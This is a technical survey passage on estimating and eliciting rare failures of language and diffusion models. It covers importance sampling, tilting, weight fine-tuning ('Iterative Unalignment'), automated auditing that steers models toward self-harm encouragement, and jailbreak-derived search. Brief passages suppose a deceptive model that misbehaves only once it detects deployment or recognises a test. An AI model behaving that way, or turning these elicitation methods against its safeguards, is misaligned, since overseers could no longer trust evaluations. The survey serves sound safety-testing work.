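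Harder events gave smaller gains. Counting training, the best gain was 35 when three tokens had to appear in order and 11 when they could appear in any order, although these events were also more common, with probabilities of about one in a million. When any order was allowed, the proposal had to cover all of them, which made its weights less even. One such event, with a probability of about four in a million, needed 4,096 draws after training, compared with 1,152 for the rarest ordered event.

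The surrogate in these tests was also unusually good. For a single token, it was the average log probability that m gave that token, so raising it almost directly made the event more likely. Few real failures have such a closely matched surrogate. In a small trial of a mismatched surrogate, the researchers trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it for events that allowed other words or required additional ones. The error grew with the mismatch. The large gains are therefore good evidence that the method can keep its importance weights stable across a long text, but weaker evidence that it would find a complicated failure in an agent.

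### The two methods on the same events

Yang and colleagues also ran the tilting method on five of their single-token events, in ten-token texts from GPT-2. The share of hits is the fraction of sampled texts that contain the token.

| Token | True probability | Hits, Iterative Unalignment | Estimate | Hits, tilting with a chain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 62% | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10^-4 |
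| atten | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 17% | 7.5 × 10^-6 | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10^-6 |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 31% | 2.4 × 10^-6 | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 35% | 9.4 × 10^-8 | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 26% | 1.3 × 10^-8 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods did well on the two more common events. For events with probability below about 10^-5, the tilting method never produced the event and returned an estimate of zero, while Iterative Unalignment stayed within 40% of the true value. The Gelman–Rubin statistic can also indicate convergence when no chain has reached E, because it compares only the chains' scores.

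Yang and colleagues chose the events, the score and the budget, so the result needs some care. By their accounting, the tilting method received 1.38 times the computation of Iterative Unalignment, but this came to only 128,000 texts, compared with 8 million in the original experiment. "iminary" would appear an expected 0.2 times in 128,000 ordinary draws, and about seven times in the 4.2 million direct samples that Dorman and colleagues used as their baseline. The small budget therefore partly explains the failure on "iminary". A larger budget alone wouldn't have been enough for "soDeliveryDate", because even 8 million ordinary draws would probably contain no example.

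The score suited Iterative Unalignment better than the chain. It rewards texts in which the model gives the target token a high probability, whether or not the token appears. Iterative Unalignment can raise that probability directly by changing the weights, while the chain can only search for openings after which p makes the token likelier, and the token must still be drawn from p. If an opening makes a one-in-a-billion token ten times as likely, the token's probability is still only one in 100 million. In the two cases where the chain found the event, tilting had made it only 1.7 and 5.8 times as common as under p. Dorman and colleagues had warned that their method needs a graded score that tracks the event closely, which the presence of a single token doesn't provide. The researchers also used the same untuned schedule of tilt strengths for all five events.

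Nobody has compared the tilting method with Iterative Unalignment on a graded score such as readability. One set of tilted runs gives the probability of every score range, while Iterative Unalignment would require training a new proposal for each threshold and a differentiable version of the readability index. The tilting method also needs only completions, whereas Iterative Unalignment needs the model's weights for training and its token probabilities for the final correction. On this evidence, Iterative Unalignment is clearly the better choice for a developer with a yes-or-no failure rarer than about one in 100,000 and a reasonable surrogate. An outside tester with a graded score and no access to the weights could use only the tilting method.

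### Three other ways to reach rare outputs

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, run many partial texts in parallel and copy the promising ones, as in the SMC methods of the first section. Because the score applies only to finished text, they train a network, called a twist function, to estimate how promising each partial text is. The training is contrastive, meaning that the network learns from the difference between texts that fit the target and texts that don't. Yang and colleagues point out that for a yes-or-no event, this requires examples of the event at the outset, and collecting them may be as hard as the original problem. Yang and colleagues tried a version without a trained twist, which looked two tokens ahead and chose which texts to copy using their own surrogate. On ten events with probabilities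 between 10^-6 and 10^-9, it was slightly less efficient than counting, because the copies soon descended from a handful of partial texts. That result doesn't show how a well-trained twist would perform.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and steer it toward the behaviour in question by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it writes. Importance weights correct for the steering. Stronger steering produces more hits but moves the proposal further from p, so they tune the strength. For every model they tested, the tuned proposal gave the lowest-variance estimates. In tests of flattery and invented facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size. According to Yang and colleagues, the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs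 with probabilities around 10^-4. The reference values are rough, because they came from 10,000 direct samples, which would contain about one such output. The method also needs examples to find the steering direction and set its strength. When Yang and colleagues trained a steering vector with their own surrogate, which needs no examples, the vector worked less well than changing the weights, especially at stricter accuracy targets.

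Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method samples every token from p, so it needs no separate proposal. It starts many texts with equal weights, pauses at set points, and groups the partial texts by how likely they seem to end in E. It then copies some texts and drops others so that each group has about the same number, while keeping each group's total weight unchanged. Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial texts look ordinary and 10 look promising. After the adjustment, each group has 500 texts, and each promising text has a fiftieth of its original weight. The estimate of p(E) is the total weight of the finished texts in E. It is unbiased however the texts are grouped, though bad groups make it noisy. The method needs no training or examples of the event.

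### How the three compare

Liu and colleagues compared these three methods on a small story model, using a toxic output with a probability of about 1.24 × 10^-5 and 14,336 samples per run. The last column gives efficiency relative to counting with the same number of samples. They report this value for their own method, and the other values come from the same formula.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency |
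|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (calculated) | 1.24 × 10^-5 | 2.9 × 10^-5 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 × 10^-5 | 4.3 × 10^-5 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Activation steering | 1.67 × 10^-5 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 × 10^-5 | 4.8 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by internal state, then score | 1.29 × 10^-5 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 2.9% | 2.2 |

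The toxicity classifier's score is not very informative early in a text, so grouping partial texts by score alone works badly. The better version first groups them by the model's internal activations, which can help predict how a text will continue, and switches to the classifier's score later.

Liu and colleagues emphasise how close the average estimates are to the true probability, but the reference value rests on 13 toxic outputs in about a million draws, so its standard error of around 28% is too large to support fine distinctions. The spread of single runs is more informative, and by that measure only the better weighted ensemble beats counting, by a factor of about two. But counting would return zero in five runs out of six, while all the other methods usually return a nonzero estimate. This is an advantage for someone who wants the right order of magnitude from one run, and the standard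 deviation doesn't reflect it. Under the 95th-percentile measure of Yang and colleagues, however, a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs still has an infinite error.

A second test measured how often Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model trained to refuse harmful requests, gave harmful answers. In three categories, the better version of the weighted ensemble had average errors of 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for activation steering and 54% to 100% for twisted SMC. In two of these categories, harmful answers weren't rare, with probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%. The weighted ensemble had no advantage over counting there, since its single runs varied by about 20% and counting with the same 1,024 samples would have had a typical error of 16% to 19%. In the rarest category, at 0.25%, single runs varied by 27%, compared with a typical error of about 62% for counting.

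Weighted ensembles help most clearly when the definition of a failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues set up each method for a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. Lowering it raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. At the lowest threshold, activation steering and twisted SMC were off by 58% and 61%, while the ensembles that used internal activations were off by only 1% to 2%. A proposal built for the old definition was not designed to cover outputs that count as failures only under the new one. Samples from a weighted ensemble always come from p, and their weights account for how the method copied and dropped them, so they remain valid for any event. The tilted samples of Dorman and colleagues should also work for a lower threshold, since they already cover the whole range of scores.

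Liu and colleagues didn't include Iterative Unalignment in their comparison, and the toxic output in their first test was about 10,000 times as common as the hardest events that Yang and colleagues tested. Reaching a probability of 10^-9 with weighted ensembles would need groups that distinguish promising texts at many successive stages, because p generates the text at every stage.

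## Finding rare inputs that are still realistic

The previous section was about how often random sampling from a fixed prompt leads to a failure. In deployment the prompts vary too, and a model may respond well to nearly all of them and badly to a few. Here p is the distribution of inputs the model will receive, and the score f measures how close an input brings the model to a bad response. Staying close to p keeps the inputs realistic, which matters because we learn little about deployment from an input that no user would send, however badly the model responds to it.

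### Two ways to tilt the inputs

Wu and Hilton study a simple version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Their models always return the most likely next token, and a "failure" occurs when that token is a chosen target. The input therefore determines whether the model fails, and p(E) is the chance that a random input produces the target. The score is the target's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability.

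All their input distributions draw each token independently, so p is a product with one factor per position, as with the coin tosses. Their first importance sampler keeps this structure and tilts each position separately:

q_i(v) proportional to p_i(v) exp(beta s_i(v))

Here v is a possible token at position i, and s_i(v) estimates how much putting v there would raise the target's logit. The estimate is the gradient of the logit, averaged over inputs drawn from q. Since q and the scores depend on each other, the sampler alternates between them. It starts from p and runs for 256 batches, each time drawing 256 inputs, updating the scores from their gradients, and tilting again. Each input that triggers the target counts with weight p(x)/q(x).

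This sampler treats each token's effect as separate from the others', so it cannot favour, for example, inputs whose last two tokens match, even if only those inputs trigger the target.

The other sampler tilts whole inputs, with q(x) proportional to p(x) exp(beta f(x)). Wu and Hilton can't sample from this q one position at a time, so they use a Metropolis–Hastings chain. Each step picks a random position, uses the gradient to suggest a promising replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change so that the chain converges to q. They adapted the suggestion rule from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training). To compute the importance weights, they also need Z, which they estimate from the chain's samples using Z = 1/E_q[exp(-beta f)].

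Wu and Hilton express the strength of the tilt as a temperature, T = 1/beta, the KL penalty weight from the first section. They tried nine temperatures from 0.2 to 5, so beta also ranged from 0.2 to 5. For each sampler, model and input distribution, they kept the temperature with the lowest error on 100 targets with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3. The chosen beta for the whole-input sampler ranged from 0.3 to 1.5. The chosen tilts may be too weak, because the test targets were rarer than the tuning targets and rarer events generally need stronger tilts. Wu and Hilton expect a moderate improvement from tuning on rarer targets.

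### Estimating without finding an input

Both samplers return zero unless they find at least one input that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such an input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations from which the model computes its logits, and fits a distribution to them. The estimate is the probability of the target under that distribution.

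Their main version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and the other containing everything else. It then assumes the parts are independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part, which turns n real activations into n^2 artificial ones. In an idealised case where both parts contribute equally to the target, a one-in-a-billion event takes only about 32,000 real inputs. If one part alone decides the outcome, the method doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed. A cruder version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

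Wu and Hilton tested all four methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. The eight input distributions produced strings of 21 to 34 tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code tokens ending in a colon, or random Spanish words. They ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities, and chose up to 256 targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could use roughly 2^16 (65,536) model runs per estimate, too few for plain counting to find most targets even once.

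The table converts their squared error in log probability into a typical factor by which estimates were too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting each position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Tilting whole inputs | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Extrapolation from two independent parts | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Extrapolation from a normal distribution | 11 | 12 | 12 |
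| Best single guess for all targets | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The paper's main error measure gives the same ranking. Tilting whole inputs does better on the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. The ranking also varies with the inputs. On the four-layer model, whole-input tilting was typically off by a factor of 2.7 for prompts that set up a pattern to continue, compared with 8.5 for separate tilting. For Spanish words, whole-input tilting was off by a factor of 9.0 and separate tilting by 6.4. Giving the two-part extrapolation many more samples improved it only up to a point, which suggests that the remaining error comes from its independence assumption.

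These figures make every method look more accurate than it would be in practice. Many estimates were zero, which the error measures can't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a safety tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without the adjustment, using a measure that accepts zeros. Both importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets, while the two-part extrapolation tended to overestimate their probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which searches the space of activations in stages, had less bias but scored worse than the extrapolation when the measure penalised underestimates heavily. Importance sampling's advantage over extrapolation in the original test may therefore not carry over to real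 use.

### Why estimate a probability at all

In adversarial training, a tester finds a bad input and trains the model not to respond badly to it. This doesn't show how many other bad inputs remain, and Wu and Hilton note that robustness to one search method generally transfers weakly to others. An estimate of p(E) accounts for all bad inputs, including any the tester hasn't found.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a companion article to Wu and Hilton's work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives three situations in which the estimate matters. A model may handle far more inputs in deployment than in training, so a failure too rare to appear in training could still happen. The inputs may also change, perhaps because an attacker chooses them. And a deceptive model might look for clues that it is in deployment and misbehave only then. For the last case, ARC proposes using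 a distribution p broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive, together with a very strict definition of catastrophe.

Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from the bad inputs that the sampler finds. Training against an extrapolated estimate could lower the probability of failures that nobody has triggered, which is why ARC remains more interested in extrapolation despite its worse results.

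Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible. Rejection sampling would take about 2^256 draws, and tilting can't guide the search because no known score rises as an input gets closer. Yet the probability is easy to estimate, because treating the hash as random gives 2^-256. This shows that estimation can be easier than search, but the estimate depends on understanding how the hash function behaves. The simple extrapolation methods they tested are far from providing that kind of understanding of a language model.

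### A strength that keeps inputs representative

A model that samples its replies may fail on a prompt only some of the time, so a natural score for prompt x is the log of its failure probability. At beta = 1, the tilted probability is proportional to p(x) times the probability that x leads to a failure. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of deployment prompts given that a failure occurs, and Z is the overall failure rate.

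Suppose prompt A appears in one conversation in a thousand and triggers a failure one time in a million, while prompt B appears in one in a billion and triggers a failure half the time. A causes twice as many failures as B, so at beta = 1 it is twice as likely under q. At beta = 2, B is 250,000 times as likely as A. Stronger tilts make prompts that reliably trigger failures more likely, and those failures are easier to study but less typical of the ones users would meet.

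*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains a model to write prompts that lead to a given response, using an objective whose optimum is this beta = 1 distribution. But its p is the target language model's own distribution over text, so the method favours fluent prompts, which aren't necessarily the ones users send.

### Tilting inside an automated audit

Skapars and Manino (2026) argue in *BLOOM-WILT* that probability estimates are less useful to developers than examples they can inspect and use as training data. They start from BLOOM, an automated auditing tool. Given a description of an unwanted behaviour, an auditor model writes scenarios and plays the user for several turns. A judge then scores each transcript from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Plain BLOOM doesn't adapt its search to the model it is testing, so it finds few strong examples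 of rare behaviours.

WILT adds a search on both sides of the conversation. On the input side, the auditor reads earlier transcripts and their scores, then revises its approach. This isn't an exponential tilt, and no explicit distribution p defines which messages are realistic. However, the judge is told to give a lower score when the auditor directly asks for the behaviour.

On the output side, WILT tilts the tested model's choice of each token:

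q(v) proportional to p(v) r(v)^beta

Here p(v) is the token's usual probability, and r(v) is its probability when the same model has instructions to show the behaviour. The score is therefore log r(v). The method excludes tokens whose usual probability is below one in 10,000. Because it rescales the probabilities at every token, the whole reply doesn't follow an exact tilt of p. Blocking forbidden words distorts a text for the same reason.

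The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on encouragement of self-harm. It shows the judge's average score as a percentage. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the untilted model assigns to the tokens in its replies.

| Method | Behaviour score | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain audit, one attempt | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Plain audit, best of eight | 51.0% | 27.5% |
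| Revising the inputs | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Tilting the replies | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| Both (WILT) | 100% | 40.0% |

All rows except the first used about the same computing time. Across four models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters and eight behaviours, WILT beat the plain audit in 30 of 32 combinations. On three behaviours, Qwen3.5-4B looked safer than Llama-3.2-3B by more than 30 points under the plain audit, but the two were equally unsafe under WILT.

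For six combinations of model and behaviour, Skapars and Manino counted how many plain replies it took for the best one to match the score of a single tilted reply. The median was 48.5, with a range of 11 to 898. A tilted reply takes more computation because the model must calculate two sets of probabilities for each token. In the main tests, five tilted rounds took about as long as eight plain ones. At that rate, tilting reaches the same score about 30 times faster in the median case.

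The evidence on naturalness is weaker. Multiplying two similar distributions sharpens them, which raises the average token probability whether or not the text is more natural. With a higher sampling temperature to offset this, the behaviour score was still 97.6%, but the typical token probability fell from 37.1% to 31.7%, still above the 27.8% for plain sampling. The high-scoring replies that plain sampling eventually found were no more probable under the tilt than earlier plain replies, so the tilt covers only some of the ways the model can fail. WILT is a good way to collect examples, but its scores don't measure how often the behaviour occurs.

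Making the inputs realistic is a separate problem. Skapars and Manino acknowledge that the scenarios can be artificial and that a capable model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. They suggest starting from real user messages.

### Why a likely input may still be cherry-picked

The usual way to keep a search realistic is to require that each input look natural or have a high probability under a model of user text. In *Project*, a short research proposal, Fabien Roger (2025) objects to both tests. Suppose the input is a log of an AI agent's work, full of timestamps accurate to the millisecond. Some combination of timestamps might make the model misbehave, much as tiny changes to pixels can fool an image classifier, and the log would still look realistic. A probability threshold wouldn't help either, because every real log contains timestamps that were just as improbable in advance.

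Suppose a log has ten timestamps whose milliseconds are random. There are 10^30 combinations, all equally likely. If one combination in 10^12 triggers a failure, there are 10^18 triggers, each as likely as any ordinary log. An optimiser with access to gradients might find one, but a million logs in deployment would have only a one-in-a-million chance of including a trigger.

A minimum probability for each token, like the one WILT applies to replies, would also fail here, since every digit has a probability of about one in ten. Roger adds that the problem arises even with short text. In a standard set of harmful requests, a typical request had a probability of about 2^-30, or one in a billion, under a language model that had seen other requests from the set. So finding one such request that causes a failure doesn't show whether a million such requests would include a failure.

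Roger's alternative limits the searcher's choice of inputs. It starts with training a simulator to imitate ordinary users. Each simulated input is determined by a random seed, the number that fixes all of a program's random choices. If the deployment will involve n inputs, the searcher may use only seeds 1 to n. With a perfect simulator, the search can find a failure about as often as a real deployment would contain one.

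Searching every seed is the same as drawing n inputs from p and checking each one. If the searcher keeps the worst case, this is best-of-n. To reduce the computation, Roger proposes splitting the seed. With n equal to one million, one seed from 1 to 1,000 determines the first half of the input, and another determines the second half. There are still a million possible inputs, but the searcher can pick a promising first half and then try only its 1,000 continuations. The general version lets the searcher switch seeds at any point, but each switch uses up part of the budget. A budget of one million allows about 20 yes-or-no choices, or full control over six random digits.

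Splitting can't make failures look much more common than they are. Each of the million inputs is still a draw from p, so the chance that at least one is in E is at most a million times p(E). But splitting can miss failures. If an opening that occurs once in a million inputs causes the failure by itself, a deployment of a million inputs has a 63% chance of including it. The split search has only 1,000 openings, so it has a 0.1% chance of including it. Finding no failures in a split search is therefore weaker evidence of safety than finding none with Roger's basic method.

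Roger reported no experiments in the proposal. He expected people to be better than language models at this kind of search and suggested a competition to find the least cherry-picked inputs that cause harm.

### Whether a KL budget answers the objection

KL divergence avoids part of the problem because it compares q with p instead of using p alone. Random timestamps add nothing to the divergence if q draws them the same way p does. In the timestamp example, making every sample a trigger would require a divergence of log(10^12), or 27.6 nats. A limit of log n, which is 13.8 nats for a million inputs, rules that out.

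However, the budget limits only an average, so a tilt can stay within it while making some inputs far more likely than they are under p. For example, a tilt toward the triggers with beta = 27.7 has a KL divergence from p of 13.6 nats, which is within the budget. About 52% of its samples would be triggers, which cause failures that would almost certainly never occur in a real deployment, and the rest would be ordinary logs.

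Limiting the largest ratio q(x)/p(x) would close this gap. If no input may become more than n times as likely, q(E) is at most n p(E), or one in a million in this example. Both of Roger's seed schemes satisfy this limit. Under the same limit, rejection sampling from p needs at most n draws on average for each sample from q. A KL budget can therefore discourage unrealistic inputs, but it can't replace Roger's rule.

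Neither limit can be checked from a single input, because both depend on how the searcher chose it. Importance sampling records that choice and corrects for it, so an input that the tilt made a trillion times as likely counts for only a trillionth as much. An optimiser can therefore search aggressively, as long as its proposal covers the other ways to fail. Multiplying the resulting estimate of p(E) by n gives the expected number of failures in deployment, which is close to what Roger's test is meant to find out.

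### Where a realistic p comes from

All these methods depend on p. Roger assumes that the simulator is perfect, which he calls somewhat unrealistic but probably fine. That seems too optimistic for rare failures, because even if the simulator's total variation distance from real inputs is only 0.1%, its estimate of the probability of a one-in-a-million failure could be off by a factor of 1,000.

Simple simulators are much less accurate than that. *AutoSim* (2026) tested a language model prompted to act as a person using a search assistant. The model wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier shown one real and one simulated message could identify the simulated one about 88% of the time. Changing the prompt barely helped, but changing the simulator's weights did, which supports Roger's plan to train a simulator.

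Developers with records of real use can avoid simulating users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations from an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mostly because the test environment differed from the real one. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error from using older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

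This approach uses a realistic p without tilting it, so it can't find very rare failures. The researchers set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about three in 100,000. Reweighting the same conversations wouldn't reveal failures that don't occur in any of them.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead generate prompts by turning random vectors into strings of tokens, using the vocabulary of a separate language model. This gives an exact, reproducible p that is easy to search. The method keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, makes small changes to them, and repeats this with a higher threshold each time. Multiplying the fractions that pass each threshold gives the probability of passing the last one. They used the method to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long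 replies, and the estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary. They therefore recommend using the probabilities to compare models under the same p, and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

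## Rare failures and extreme states from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an output by removing noise in steps. During training, developers add random noise to real examples until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise at every stage. Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the gradient of log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of examples at noise level t. This gradient points toward more probable states. (Diffusion researchers call it "the score", but it is unrelated to the score f.) To generate an output, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes small steps along the gradient, usually adding some fresh noise at each step. Guidance adds the gradient of f to each step, so the sample drifts toward outputs with high f.

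### Why guidance only approximates the tilt

Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives the push that would make the finished outputs follow the tilted distribution q. At a noisy state x, it is the gradient of log h_t(x), where

h_t(x) = E_p[exp(beta f(X_0)) | X_t = x]

X_t is the noisy state, X_0 is the finished output, and h_t averages exp(beta f) over every finished output that x might become. The same kind of look-ahead average would allow exact sampling of tilted text one token at a time, and it is just as hard to compute for diffusion models. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes h_t as generally intractable and notes that approximations usually need compute-heavy gradients or many trial completions.

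Many methods therefore replace log h_t with beta times the average score of the finished output, as *VaLoP* (2026) does. Lu shows that the two agree only when beta is small. Suppose f is 1 for a rare kind of output and 0 for the rest, and that one noisy state has a 1% chance of ending as the rare kind while a second has a 2% chance. At beta = 10, the exact tilt doubles the second state's probability relative to the first. Using the average score raises it by a factor of only e^0.1, or about 1.1.

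A version that uses less compute evaluates f only once, at the average finished output. The result can be badly wrong when a noisy state could still become either of two very different outputs, because the average may resemble neither.

Image generators often use classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's predictions with and without a prompt and exaggerates the difference. Lu points out that this also differs from exponential tilting unless the guidance strength is 1, because it averages the likelihood before raising it to a power, while tilting requires raising it to the power before averaging.

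### Searching for failures with DiffTilt

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use guidance to find inputs that make a simulated vehicle or controller break a stated rule. They note that a failure may require two unlikely events together. If a dangerous situation has probability delta, and the system then reacts badly with probability epsilon, ordinary sampling needs about 1/(delta epsilon) tries to find a failure, or about a million if both probabilities are one in a thousand.

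Their reference model p is a diffusion model of inputs and the resulting behaviour together, trained on 500 or 4,000 simulated pairs. DiffTilt then works as follows:

1. It draws 4, 8 or 16 scenarios from p and runs them in the simulator, stopping if one fails.
2. It trains a network f to predict how close a scenario comes to breaking the rule.
3. It generates a set of candidates with guidance toward f and picks one with probability proportional to exp(beta f).
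4. It runs that candidate's input in the simulator, adds the result to the training data for f, and returns to step 2 to retrain f, repeating the cycle until it finds a failure or runs out of budget.

Step 3 picks a candidate by soft best-of-n. If guidance sampled the tilt exactly, picking from many candidates this way would double the tilt's strength to 2 beta. The simulator receives only the input, so any failure that DiffTilt reports is real, even if the diffusion model predicted the behaviour wrongly.

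### When tilting raises the failure rate

Let E be the set of failures. Tilting multiplies the odds of E by

E_p[exp(beta f) | E] / E_p[exp(beta f) | not E]

so it raises the failure rate exactly when the average of exp(beta f) is higher among failures than among non-failures. A higher average score isn't enough. Suppose every failure scores 1, while 999 in 1,000 non-failures score 0 and the other one scores 2. At beta = 1 the tilt multiplies the odds of failure by 2.7, but at beta = 10 it divides them by 22, because the few overrated non-failures take over. The change comes at a beta of about 6.9.

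Khandait and colleagues show that no positive beta can lower the failure rate if, for every score threshold, failures are at least as likely as non-failures to exceed it. Every positive beta then raises the rate unless the two groups have identical score distributions. They get a stronger result by assuming that every failure scores at least m above every non-failure. The failure rate is then at least as high as it would be with a yes-or-no score at a strength of beta times m, so it approaches one as beta grows.

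The paper's first assumption about the score has its inequality reversed. As printed, it requires the highest score among non-failures to exceed the highest among failures, although the text describes a score that is positively correlated with failure. Under the printed version, a strong tilt would generally eliminate failures. The main theorems don't depend on this assumption, because they state their own conditions. The corrected assumption would be enough to make the failure rate approach one as beta grows, provided p gives the top-scoring failures some probability, but not to show how fast.

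Two corollaries contain a related mistake. They compare the lowest score among failures with the lowest score among non-failures, but the proof requires the highest score among non-failures. The example with the overrated non-failures satisfies the condition as printed, but its failure rate goes to zero.

### The comparison with conditional sampling

Khandait and colleagues claim that tilting strictly outperforms conditional sampling, which chooses a situation and then lets the model generate the reaction. Their proof lets the conditional sampler choose situations however it likes but not change the reactions. For example, if no situation leads to failure more than 90% of the time, the conditional sampler's failure rate can't exceed 90%, while tilting situations and reactions together can produce a rate approaching 100%.

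This comparison favors the tilt, which uses a score that already separates failures from everything else, while the 1/(delta epsilon) figure is for a sampler that draws situations from p without using the score. With an equally informative score for situations, a conditional sampler could concentrate on the dangerous ones, which would cut the million tries to a thousand.

The tilt loses its remaining advantage once the chosen input is run in the simulator. If the system reacts randomly, the simulator generates a new reaction, which fails only as often as that input normally leads to failure, so DiffTilt would face the same cap as conditional sampling. If the system is deterministic, as in all the benchmarks, each input either always causes a failure or never does, so conditional sampling has no cap below 100%. Khandait and colleagues prove that in this case their tilt reduces to a tilt over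 inputs, but they argue that modelling the behaviour still helps because it provides an approximate gradient when the simulator is a black box.

The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to learn the score f and sample from q. Learning f takes simulator runs. Sampling q exactly by rejection would take at least as many draws from p as sampling p until failures appear, though a draw from the model can take much less computation than a simulator run. Guidance avoids these extra draws but doesn't sample q exactly, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the candidates that DiffTilt generates.

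### What the benchmarks show

The experiments compare DiffTilt with FReaK, an established method that fits a simplified model of the system and searches it by optimisation. They therefore don't test tilting against conditional sampling. They cover ten rules for an automatic transmission, six for a line of five cars, and six scenarios with a tractor and trailer. In the tractor-trailer scenarios, the rule is that the vehicle never reaches a goal position, so reaching it counts as a failure.

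The table gives some of the results, with ten runs per method. DiffTilt had 4,000 training pairs and 16 starting scenarios. The simulation counts are averages over successful runs.

| Test | FReaK successes | FReaK simulations | DiffTilt successes | DiffTilt simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: first gear stays engaged | 10 | 8.7 | 0 | – |
| Cars: gaps keep reopening for 5 seconds | 10 | 176.7 | 3 | 25.3 |
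| Cars: all gaps stay above 7.5 units | 10 | 110.5 | 10 | 18.1 |
| Trailer: no obstacles, tight tolerances | 1 | 133 | 10 | 30.9 |
| Trailer: random obstacles | 1 | 110 | 10 | 44.9 |
| Trailer: wide parking space | 10 | 26.8 | 10 | 56.3 |

FReaK broke all 16 transmission and car rules in every run. DiffTilt never broke three of the transmission rules. Two of those concern gears, where many different inputs get the same score and the gradient gives no direction. DiffTilt averaged fewer than 16 simulations on five of the 16 rules, so some of its runs must have succeeded during the initial draws, before any tilting.

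The counts also leave out the training pairs. FReaK broke all six car rules with about 348 simulations in total, fewer than the 500 pairs in the smaller training set. DiffTilt can reuse its trained model for new rules, but on these systems it would need to do so for many rules to make up for the simulations used in training.

The tractor-trailer results are more favourable to DiffTilt. If FReaK's failed runs used their full budget of 216 simulations, it needed about 2,000 simulations per success in each of the two hardest scenarios. One success in each would therefore take about as many simulations as generating DiffTilt's 4,000 training pairs. DiffTilt also used a more informative score, a running cost based on progress toward the goal, which FReaK can't use. This is a practical advantage, but it means the results don't isolate the effect of tilting.

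The researchers tried five values of beta from 1 to 100 and chose 10 for the trailer, 20 for the transmission and 100 for the cars. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) offers a more systematic rule for image generators, which is to use the smallest beta that reaches a target average score for each prompt.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. A diffusion model trained to sample failures found collisions in simulated merges and cut-ins, where ordinary random simulation found none. A reinforcement learning method that searches for the most likely disturbances leading to a crash also found collisions in these scenarios.

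### Estimating the probability as well

DiffTilt finds failures but can't show how likely they are. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, recover the probabilities by recording how far guidance has distorted the sampling. Their method, DireSMC, fixes beta at 1 and puts the strength of the tilt into f. Since q(x) = p(x) exp(f(x))/Z, multiplying by exp(-f) undoes the tilt:

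p(E) = Z E_q[exp(-f(x)) 1_E(x)]

where 1_E(x) is 1 inside E and 0 outside. The same weights, applied only to samples in E and rescaled, turn draws from q into draws from p(x|E).

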